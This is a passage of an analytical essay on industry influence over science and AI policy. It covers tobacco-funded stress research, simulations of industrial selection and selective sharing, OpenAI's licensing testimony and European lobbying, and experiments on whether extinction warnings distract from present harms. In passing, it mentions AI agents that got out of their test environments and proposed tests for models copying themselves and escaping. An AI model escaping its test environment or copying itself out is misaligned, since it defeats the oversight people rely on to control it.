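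Selye's connection with ordinary cigarette advertising is looser. KPBS's *The Secret History Behind The Science Of Stress* (2014) includes a 1935 advertisement, from a year before Selye's letter, in which Lucky Strike offered its cigarettes as an antidote to anxiety. Copywriters already had the idea that cigarettes were calming, but Selye could give it scientific authority.

Selye is a poor example of a researcher unaffected by industry money. A lawyers' memo described him as "willing to write for us" and said he wanted a guideline. The lawyers proposed that he comment on how unlikely it was that smoking could cause cardiovascular disease. Mark Petticrew, the public health researcher who led the search of the documents, told NPR that industry lawyers vetted Selye's papers and agreed on their wording. In 1967 Selye told readers of a medical magazine that he did not use cigarettes, and that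 he was leaving government-funded research out of his argument because he depended on it and might not be objective. He did not mention the tobacco lawyers. His views in 1936 were his own, but that does not show that what he wrote in 1966 was independent of the industry.

The industry also paid for research on the "Type A" personality, the driven, impatient type that two American cardiologists described in the 1950s as prone to heart attacks. Petticrew knew of only four studies that showed Type A behaviour to be a risk factor for illness and heart disease, and in three of them the researchers had received money from the tobacco industry or had some contact with it. He warned against concluding that all such research is tainted. We also can't tell from the count whether the money changed what those researchers found or went to people who would have found it anyway.

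### Paying the doctors who already agreed

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that choosing which scientists to fund can be enough to mislead a whole profession. In their example, most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, so it seemed likely that drugs that suppress arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed this, warned in 1979 that the drugs could sometimes make an arrhythmia worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died, which takes years to establish, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle looked at whether the arrhythmia went away, which takes days or weeks.

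Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his earlier views, published prolifically, and chaired a conference that the manufacturers had convened on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry money were using the quicker measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs sharply raised patients' chances of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that they caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many of the industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, which would be surprising if the companies had bribed them.

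Some of them may still have been biased without noticing. To exclude that possibility, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgment. Twenty researchers compare a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time, with no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time. In each round, every researcher tries whichever option he thinks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. Because their methods differ, the success rate that researcher $i$ observes for the drug, $p_i$, varies around 45 per cent from researcher to researcher. Someone who counts a suppressed arrhythmia as a success will have a high $p_i$.

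The industry does one thing. It funds researcher $i$ if

$$p_i > 0.45 + T,$$

where $T$ is a threshold that Holman and Bruner set at 0.03. Anyone whose methods make the drug look more than 48 per cent successful gets money, and can run more trials per round than before. His colleagues therefore see more data from a method that flatters the drug. He also trains more successors. Researchers occasionally leave, and a newcomer takes over the methods of researcher $k$ with probability

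$$\frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n},$$

where $E$ is the number of trials each one runs. The more the industry spends, the less often the community settles on the better option. If all the researchers use identical methods, the industry has nobody to select and the effect vanishes.

Even without industry money, the simulated community sometimes reached the wrong answer because its methods varied, so a mistaken consensus is not in itself evidence of a sponsor. The simulation also assumes that the industry knows every researcher's bias in advance, which no real company could. But in later simulations, the industry had to learn by trial and error whose results were favourable, and it could still move the consensus.

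Holman and Bruner found that public money can make the problem worse if a government agency gives it to the most productive researchers, because industry funding made many of them productive. For public money to help, the agency has to leave out industry-funded work when it compares applicants.

In a smaller, hypothetical example, ten researchers study heart disease in office workers. Seven mainly blame smoking, three mainly blame stress, and each publishes two papers a year. Of the 20 papers, 6 blame stress, or 30 per cent. A cigarette company then gives the three enough money to publish eight papers each a year. Now 24 of the 38 papers, or 63 per cent, blame stress. An outside reader who samples the journals will think most experts blame stress, even though the experts are still split seven to three and all of them believe what they wrote.

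Counting researchers instead of papers would correct the impression only for a while. Suppose one of the seven retires and his successor learns from one of the remaining nine, chosen with probability proportional to output, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. The chance that the successor joins the stress school is 24 in 36, compared with 6 in 18 without the company's money. If he joins and the company funds him too, 73 per cent of the papers will blame stress, and so will four of the ten experts, up from three.

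### Passing on only the convenient results

A company can also mislead people without funding any scientists. Weatherall and his coauthors simulated what they call selective sharing. Scientists test a new treatment that works 55 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the old one, but they do not know whether the new treatment's true rate is 55 or 45 per cent. Policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical, hear from some of the scientists, and update correctly on everything they hear. A propagandist watches all the scientists and forwards to the policymakers every result that makes the new treatment look worse. He fabricates no results and does not interfere with anyone's research. In many runs, the scientists all became at least 99 per cent sure that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite.

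Some arithmetic with settings that Weatherall and colleagues used, 20 scientists with ten patients each per round, shows how this can happen. When a policymaker learns of $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{better} \mid s, f)}{P(\text{worse} \mid s, f)} = \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{s-f} \times \frac{P(\text{better})}{P(\text{worse})},$$

so all that matters is the surplus of successes over failures. The average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a surplus of 1. By chance, though, about 26 per cent of such small studies have more failures than successes. That is about five studies a round, with an average surplus of −3, and the propagandist forwards them all, for a total of about −16. A policymaker who listens to ten of the scientists gets +10 from them and −16 from him, and moves further from the truth every round. She would have to listen to 16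 of the 20 to come out ahead.

She counts some studies twice, because she hears about them from both the scientist and the propagandist. If she recognised the repeats, nine scientists would be enough to outweigh the propagandist. Larger studies help even more. If each study has 100 patients, the misleading ones still add up to about −16 a round, but each scientist now contributes +10, so listening to two of them is enough.

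Hiring more scientists doesn't help if the policymaker still listens to the same number of them, because the additional scientists also produce more flukes for the propagandist to forward. A long scientific debate can hurt for the same reason. Even a well-meaning journalist who reports one study from each side slows policymakers' progress toward the truth, though in the simulations they eventually reached it.

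Weatherall and colleagues point out that selective sharing can work better than commissioning research and burying the unwelcome results, because it is cheaper and nobody can dismiss the studies as the company's own. The two methods also reinforce each other, since a company that funds researchers whose results suit it will later have more of those results to share. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historians for evidence that tobacco companies did this, and offer their simulations as evidence that the strategy could have worked as the historians say it did.

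### Who held the view first, and why people hear it now

The independent origin of AI risk arguments establishes who first held the view that AI could cause human extinction, but it doesn't explain why that view now gets hearings and headlines. Other sincere people held different views about AI in 2013, and some of those views have received less attention.

A lobbyist who wants a licensing law can share expert opinion selectively, quoting Hinton to a legislator and leaving out the professors who think the danger is remote. Even though Hinton sincerely believes what he said, the legislator will get a poor idea of how the profession is divided. An opponent of the law can do the same by quoting only LeCun.

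Industrial selection would more probably work on disagreements among the people who are worried. Some of them think companies should stop building more powerful models, and others think companies should keep building them and learn to make them safe. An AI company has an obvious reason to fund the second group, whose work it needs, even if it has no interest in regulation. But the effect on a reader could be much the same as in the example of the ten researchers, with the people who want companies to stop building publishing less and training fewer students.

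Companies seldom disclose what they spend on their own safety staff, so the public record of who pays whom is incomplete, but some of the outside funding is known. Anthropic runs a fellowship that pays people from outside the company to spend some months on safety research with its staff, and it has later hired some of them. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund backed by Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to it in February 2026. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, invited proposals for technical safety research in February of that year and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Its main funder, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so the foundation's money is not entirely separate from the companies.

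Companies also control access to their models, which some research requires. When METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. Such terms vary between evaluators and have changed since. A researcher who will need the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that makes it, although METR's disclosure suggests that it was not anxious to please OpenAI.

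Opponents of regulation are well funded too. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict state AI laws in the US, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta started its own fund the following month. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. This money pays for politics, not research, so it isn't comparable to the grants, but it makes it hard to argue that all the industry's money supports one position.

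### What would tell selection from evidence

Warnings about AI may be prominent because the evidence for them improved. AI systems became far more capable after 2020, which would have alarmed people regardless of who funded research. The concern also extends well beyond researchers the companies fund, to Hinton, Bengio and many of the conference authors in the surveys. And AI companies spend most of their research money on people who make the systems more capable, so their funding probably doesn't select for pessimists.

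This is a good reply, but agreement among researchers without industry money can't settle the matter. In cardiology, those researchers had also adopted Morganroth's measure, because by then it was standard practice.

Records of individual researchers over time would better distinguish these explanations. If companies select researchers who already agree with them, those researchers should keep their opinions after being funded and publish more. If companies corrupt researchers, as happened to some extent with Selye, the researchers' opinions or wording should shift after they are funded. If evidence is changing opinions, both funded and unfunded researchers should change their views soon after important results, not soon after grants. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and 2023 is a particularly bad year to study because the models, the publicity and the money all grew together.

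Funders could help by releasing anonymised scores for the applications they received. One could then compare applicants who barely won a grant with those who barely missed one, and see how much the money added to their output and invitations to testify. One could also check whether any company has dropped a researcher whose findings became inconvenient, as the drug companies dropped Winkle. To detect selective sharing, somebody could compare the experts and studies that a company cites to legislators with a random sample from the field.

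Much of this information is in company files. Selye's dealings with the tobacco lawyers became public only some twenty years after his death, after lawsuits had forced the industry to release its documents.

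## OpenAI's licensing proposal and its lobbying in Europe, 2023 to 2025

A company's requests to lawmakers are easier to study than its research grants, because executives make many of them in public and some governments release the rest. OpenAI's requests between 2022 and 2025 seem to contradict one another. In September 2022, the company asked European officials not to classify its models as high-risk. In May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to require licenses for companies like his. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release a model.

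OpenAI asked for both strict and light rules, so its record can help us decide between two opposite versions of the use claim. One is that companies talk about catastrophe to shut out rivals, and the other is that they do it to delay or soften rules.

### The licence Altman proposed

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He then proposed tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts.

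Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold for a licence should be. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing that goes into a model, but he would prefer to define the threshold by what the model can do, such as manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, or help create new biological agents. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and not for "what these models are capable of today". He said reaching that point might take a long time.

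Extinction played a small part in Altman's case for licensing. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a 2015 sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, remarked that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

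The independent-origin reply applies to Altman's support for regulation as well as his fears about AI. In March 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI, so he did not invent this position to protect the company. But he added that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". By 2023 he was running a leading AI company, and its competitors would want to know who decides which companies are good.

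### Which companies a licence would have burdened

Altman gave the senators no figure for the computing threshold, but the European Union later chose one. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. A startup that trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$, nearly four times the threshold.

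A line drawn there would have exempted the small startup but covered both Meta and OpenAI. GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The licence could still have hurt Meta more than OpenAI. OpenAI runs its models on servers it controls, so it could withdraw one if an agency revoked the licence. Meta let anyone download Llama and could not recall the copies. An agency might reasonably have refused to license such a release.

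The threshold might also have to go up or down, Altman told Ossoff, as researchers found more efficient algorithms. If a new method let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the agency would have to cut the threshold to a tenth to catch it, and firms that had been exempt would then need licenses. The change would be justified on safety grounds, and it would still benefit the large companies.

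Requiring licences only for future models also resembles the scrubber rule, which exempted existing power plants. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, its best model in 2023, without a licence. But this advantage would have been brief, because a language model is out of date within a year or two and OpenAI would have needed a licence for its replacement, whereas a coal plant can run for decades.

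The other two witnesses made different proposals. Marcus, an academic who has also founded AI companies, wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before a company could offer a product to 100 million people. His review would have applied to products like ChatGPT, which Altman's licence would not have covered. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI but not the technology itself. Her plan would have burdened OpenAI less than Altman's, so he could have supported it if he had wanted only the lightest possible regulation.

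In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for a licensing law that named GPT-4 as an example of the models it would cover. They took up Altman's idea but removed the feature that protected his current product. Congress never passed the law.

### Andreessen's accusation

Three weeks after the hearing, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that applied Yandle's theory to AI. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI was dangerous, although he suspected that some of them were paid to say so. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from competition by startups and open-source software. He also argued that AI will not decide to kill anyone, because it is not alive and has no wants. He may be wrong about this, but his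 argument does not rely on the companies' profits.

Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reports that Andreessen said on a podcast the following month that these companies wanted rules only a firm with "fleets of lawyers" could satisfy. He compared the likely result with the American banking law of 2010, saying that the largest banks had helped to write it and that they had survived it unchanged. When Confino asked which big companies he meant, a spokesperson for Andreessen's firm declined to give examples.

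Andreessen had interests of his own. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in startups, which a licence might have kept out of the market, and he sat on the board of Meta, whose open models a licence might have stopped. But TechCrunch had reported in April 2023 that the firm was also buying shares in OpenAI, which would have risen in value if the licence worked as he feared. Still, probably more of the firm's money was in companies that a licence might have hurt.

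Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, question the sincerity of some accusations of capture, particularly those from companies that would gain if lawmakers believed them, and cite Andreessen among their examples. They also cite a study of Boston, where accusations of capture helped to justify deregulating the ride-for-hire business. Like a warning of extinction, an accusation of capture can therefore serve a commercial purpose, and it may be just as sincere.

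### What OpenAI asked of European officials

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use and put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the customer chooses the use. During 2022 some lawmakers wanted to classify the models themselves as high-risk.

Billy Perrigo of *Time* obtained OpenAI's response through freedom-of-information requests to the Commission and reported on it in June 2023. In the seven-page paper, dated September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. The company also opposed an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for human work, because it thought a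 requirement to label such material would be enough.

The European Parliament's draft of June 2023 gave general-purpose models a shorter list of duties instead of treating them as inherently high-risk. OpenAI told *Time* that it had written the paper at the request of European policymakers and that the law had changed a good deal since. Shortly after his Senate testimony, Altman had said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

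In both Washington and Brussels, OpenAI wanted light rules for the models it was selling. In Washington it also wanted strict rules for more powerful models that nobody had yet built. Many readers saw hypocrisy in Altman asking for regulation in Washington while his company resisted it in Brussels, but the two requests are more consistent than they look. A company trying to escape regulation would make them, and so would someone who honestly believed that GPT-3 was harmless and its distant successors might not be.

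Google and Microsoft had asked European officials for similar treatment. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that 77 per cent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with the industry. Others described companies' attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its computing threshold so that fewer models would meet it. The French company Mistral lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it, with help from Cédric O, a former French official who had joined the company.

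The Act that governments adopted in 2024 nevertheless put duties on developers of all general-purpose models, and stricter duties, including safety testing and incident reporting, on developers of models above the threshold. These two levels resemble the ones Altman had described to Ossoff, but the Act doesn't require a licence. In July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the code of practice that explains how to comply, while Meta refused to sign it.

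### Altman's testimony in 2025

On 8 May 2025 Altman appeared at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that was mainly about how the United States could stay ahead of China. Fortune (2025) quoted his request for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" and contrasted it with his earlier testimony. *The Washington Post* reported his warning that requiring government approval before powerful AI is released would be disastrous for America's lead. In 2023 he had listed a licensing agency first among his proposals.

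This reversal fits the theory that OpenAI wanted to shut out rivals. It is only weak evidence for that theory, though, which could also have explained Altman opposing licences in 2023 or supporting them in 2025. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI had the strongest model on the market, and requiring a licence for anything more powerful would have slowed the firms trying to catch up. By 2025 several had caught up, and a company in a close race has more to lose from waiting for approval.

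A sustained effort to get the licence into law would be better evidence for the charge of regulatory capture. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to *MIT Technology Review*. But the three Senate bills it endorsed in July 2024, on voluntary AI standards, AI education and computing for researchers, would not have created a licence. If OpenAI had expected to profit greatly from a licence, it would probably have tried harder to get one.

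The account in which OpenAI wanted to soften or postpone rules fits better. The company resisted a heavy classification in 2022, excluded its current products from the licence it proposed in 2023, and rejected prior approval in 2025. Its own assessment of its models makes the 2025 rejection harder to defend. Altman had suggested requiring a licence for models with certain capabilities, including helping to create new biological agents. In February 2025 OpenAI said in its safety report on its deep research tool that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The models had not necessarily crossed Altman's line, which concerned new agents, but they were much closer to it when he opposed licensing in 2025 than when he supported it in 2023.

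Altman may have changed his mind. He told senators in 2025 that he had become more afraid of regulation going too far, and Chinese competition was a more pressing concern after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model that January. But the new administration also disliked AI regulation, so we can't tell from his testimony alone whether his beliefs had changed or he was adapting to his audience.

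Yet the use claim is about talk of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI did not rely on such talk when it argued for lighter rules. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not high-risk and described its precautions. In 2025 Altman talked about China. He emphasized danger in 2023, when he asked for a stricter rule than OpenAI sought in 2022 or 2025. This record is fairly good evidence that OpenAI tried to soften regulation, but poor evidence that it used warnings of catastrophe to do so.

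### Fears of weak rules and fears of barriers

OpenAI's record may not be typical of the industry, which several researchers have studied more widely. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked them what the public interest required, and which companies were trying to influence policy and how. Two members of the team coded the transcripts independently.

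Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition. One said that developers were not yet seeking regulatory barriers to competition because they had not turned their products into a successful business. Another thought the idea "just simply doesn't apply" when training a model costs a billion dollars. That argument is sensible for fees and paperwork, since $10 million in compliance costs would add only 1 per cent, but it is less convincing for a licence that an agency can refuse.

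Among methods of industry influence, the experts most often worried about agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies told policymakers that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or that safety conflicted with innovation. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. A former congressional staffer described something close to industrial selection, in which companies support people whose sincere "ideological commitments" happen to match their own. Another expert thought that some companies genuinely wanted regulation but that others with more selfish aims could co-opt their positions.

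These numbers show how many experts mentioned a problem, not how often it occurs. Wei and colleagues found their experts partly through referrals and looked only for harmful influence. The interviews took place before any of the new AI laws were being enforced. Still, the AI policy experts were much less worried about Andreessen's cartel than about having no effective rules.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found a similar pattern in news coverage. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, political donations and retaliation against whistleblowers, and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection shared among researchers, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the AI Act. Two people read each article. The team found 249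 instances of the mechanisms and also recorded the arguments that companies and officials used to justify the conduct.

The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. The team sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which was the risk of extinction, even though one of the periods began just before the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, when such warnings were prominent. But the list of mechanisms may have influenced what the readers noticed, because it has an entry for playing down risks and none for exaggerating them. The closest is "hyping" a technology's abilities.

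There are also reasons to be cautious about the count of 249. Before they discussed their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the shared collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters stories. And the most frequent mechanisms included breaking or misreading existing laws on copyright, privacy and competition, which a company can do without capturing the regulator.

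Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the 2023 hearing at which Altman testified and five others held by the same subcommittee over the next sixteen months. She searched 15 hours of testimony for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated. She found three: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI carries American values. Senators often dropped the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said that his systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among the technology's uses.

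Leach argues that these ideas made strong regulation seem futile or unpatriotic. Blumenthal, for example, said that a pause in AI development was not going to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach's evidence shows that senators and executives talked alike, but it can't show who persuaded whom, since American politicians praised innovation long before OpenAI existed. She also quotes Altman selectively, citing his wish to protect small companies and open-source projects as an example of resistance to regulation but leaving out what he said next, that more powerful systems should need a licence.

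### Safety work as an argument against law

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how work on AI safety could weaken regulation. They compare it to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to deprive a larger one of fuel. A company publishes a voluntary safety policy, tests its models under that policy, and pays for research on better tests. Lawmakers see that somebody is dealing with the problem and feel less need for binding rules.

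Their best example is tests for dangerous abilities. Companies call the tests rigorous when explaining why the public can rely on voluntary policies, but immature when explaining why legislators should wait. Writing about a California bill in 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei cited the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the same tests nascent in a 2023 submission to the US government.

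The two descriptions can both be true, because a test can be good enough to use but too new to write into a statute that will stand for ten years. A legislature could solve this by requiring tests and letting an agency update them, roughly as Altman had proposed to Kennedy. OpenAI's 2023 submission also supported licences for future, highly capable models, so it is a weak example of a company using uncertainty to avoid binding rules. Anthropic's letter is a better example, although it objected to prescriptive legislation, not to every law.

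Yew and Judge say that a safety technique can protect people and also help a company avoid regulation, and that policymakers who ask only whether it works will miss the second effect. They do not argue that the techniques fail. Their argument is the use claim applied to laboratory methods.

Others think the greater danger comes from safety laws themselves. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI & Society* in 2025 that AI safety rules are especially open to capture, and that powerful companies could exploit them for economic or political advantage. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases a similar argument on Yandle's theory. It says that legislators know little about AI and must rely on the companies for expertise, and that public fear makes them want to act quickly. It also says that fierce competition gives the companies a motive. R Street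 reports that five or six firms have taken turns in the lead and that prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

R Street calls many safety advocates "undoubtedly sincere" and says that capture could happen anyway. Its argument makes capture plausible, but the same conditions, such as lawmakers' dependence on the industry for expertise, would help companies just as much if they wanted to weaken a good law. R Street proposes leaving most governance to private standards, insurers and the companies themselves. Yew and Judge think this is what the companies are trying to achieve.

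### Proof of capture and the origin of the ideas

None of this research meets Carpenter's standard, which requires proof that the industry moved policy away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues come closest to stating it, since they adapt their definition of capture partly from his. But their experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most did not think American policy had already been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure causes or the extent of capture. Leach describes how influence might work, as do Yew and Judge, but none of them compares the resulting policy with what lawmakers would otherwise have done. Metcalf's argument that rules are vulnerable is about what may happen.

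The European case is the best one for testing the charge of regulatory capture, because OpenAI's request, the earlier proposals and the final law are all documented. A researcher could compare successive drafts with what each company requested and when. Even then, it would be hard to separate OpenAI's influence from that of Google, Microsoft and the governments that wanted to protect their own AI companies. The researcher would also have to show that the high-risk classification was the better policy, and many people with no commercial interest thought it was a poor fit for a model with thousands of uses.

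The origin of the risk arguments plays no part in these analyses. Wei and colleagues ask what policy resulted and who influenced it, Birhane and colleagues ask what companies did, and Yew and Judge ask how a safety technique affects regulation. Leach pays the most attention to who is speaking. She lists Yoshua Bengio, whom defenders of the origin reply cite as an independent scientist, as a witness from both academia and the technology industry. Those defenders could fairly object to the industry label, but listing him under academia alone would not change her finding, which concerns the ideas senators took from the hearings and not who first thought of them.

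## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Talk of extinction could help AI companies, even without any licence or lobbying, if it left lawmakers with less time for the harms that AI products already cause. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, made this complaint and urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Part of the complaint can be tested in an experiment, unlike most of what critics allege.

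### The distraction claim

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives turn attention from present harms to enormous future ones. He describes this as new, and contrasts it with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In early 2023, European politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and rules on those threatened the AI companies' profits. In his account, warnings about the end of civilisation made such problems look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission,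 repeated the wording of the extinction statement that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States.

Kayser-Bril thinks the companies probably noticed how powerful the idea of AI risk was and pushed it. He doesn't say they invented it, so he could fully accept that it originated independently of them.

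Kayser-Bril overstates the contrast with tobacco. Cigarette companies also publicised real dangers, such as asbestos, to draw attention away from their own product. AI companies are unusual in publicising the danger of their own product. Kayser-Bril remarks that even the nuclear industry always played down the catastrophes its reactors might cause. He takes this as a sign of how novel the AI companies' strategy is, but it might also mean that the strategy is a bad one, or that the executives are worried.

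Some of his other evidence is weak. He says that executives including Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a moratorium and then did not observe it, but Altman and Amodei never signed the letter. He also says that Musk promoted the "hyperloop", an imaginary transport system, to block a high-speed railway in California, and that the trick worked, but California started building the railway in 2015.

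Sarah Shoker, the former OpenAI employee who criticised the companies' warnings in September 2026, made a similar argument. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, she said Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres' environmental effects, mass surveillance or recent incidents of uncontrolled hacking. The hacking is a poor fit for this list, because several of the incidents involved AI agents that got out of their test environments, and people who fear a loss of control cite those incidents as early examples of it.

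Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*, says of OpenAI's requests for regulation that "there's always a qualifier," such as a threshold that leaves out everything already on sale. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 had such a threshold. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and report a broader complaint from critics, that the subject takes up intellectual, regulatory and material resources that would do more good elsewhere. They also say that Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance helped bring the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policymaking. This is hard to believe, because Andreessen had published an essay dismissing the risk.

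The strongest form of the distraction claim grants that the danger may be real and the executives sincere. But legislators, reporters and foundations have limited time and money, so focusing on future AI leaves them less for present AI. Companies benefit from discussion of the future because rules about the future cost them less. This is right only if the warnings draw more attention to catastrophe, that attention is taken from present harms, and companies escape rules they would otherwise have faced. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions causal steps of this kind. It suggests, for example, that ChatGPT caused the boom in AI investment, and that the boom then caused the fears. ChatGPT presumably also made people more worried about cheating and deepfakes.

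### What Hoes and Gilardi found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings make ordinary readers less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

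Each participant in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the treatment groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

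The existential headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The distraction claim predicts that the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms. These are the changes in those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
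| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5 per cent level, three or four would look significant by chance alone.

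Six of the seven changes are in the wrong direction for the distraction claim. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which only just misses significance after the adjustment and deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. The third study gives some idea of how seriously to take it. Its estimate for the same rating was +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45, which implies a standard error of about 0.11/0.755, or 0.146. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then

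$$0.11 \pm 1.96 \times 0.146 \approx -0.18 \text{ to } +0.40.$$

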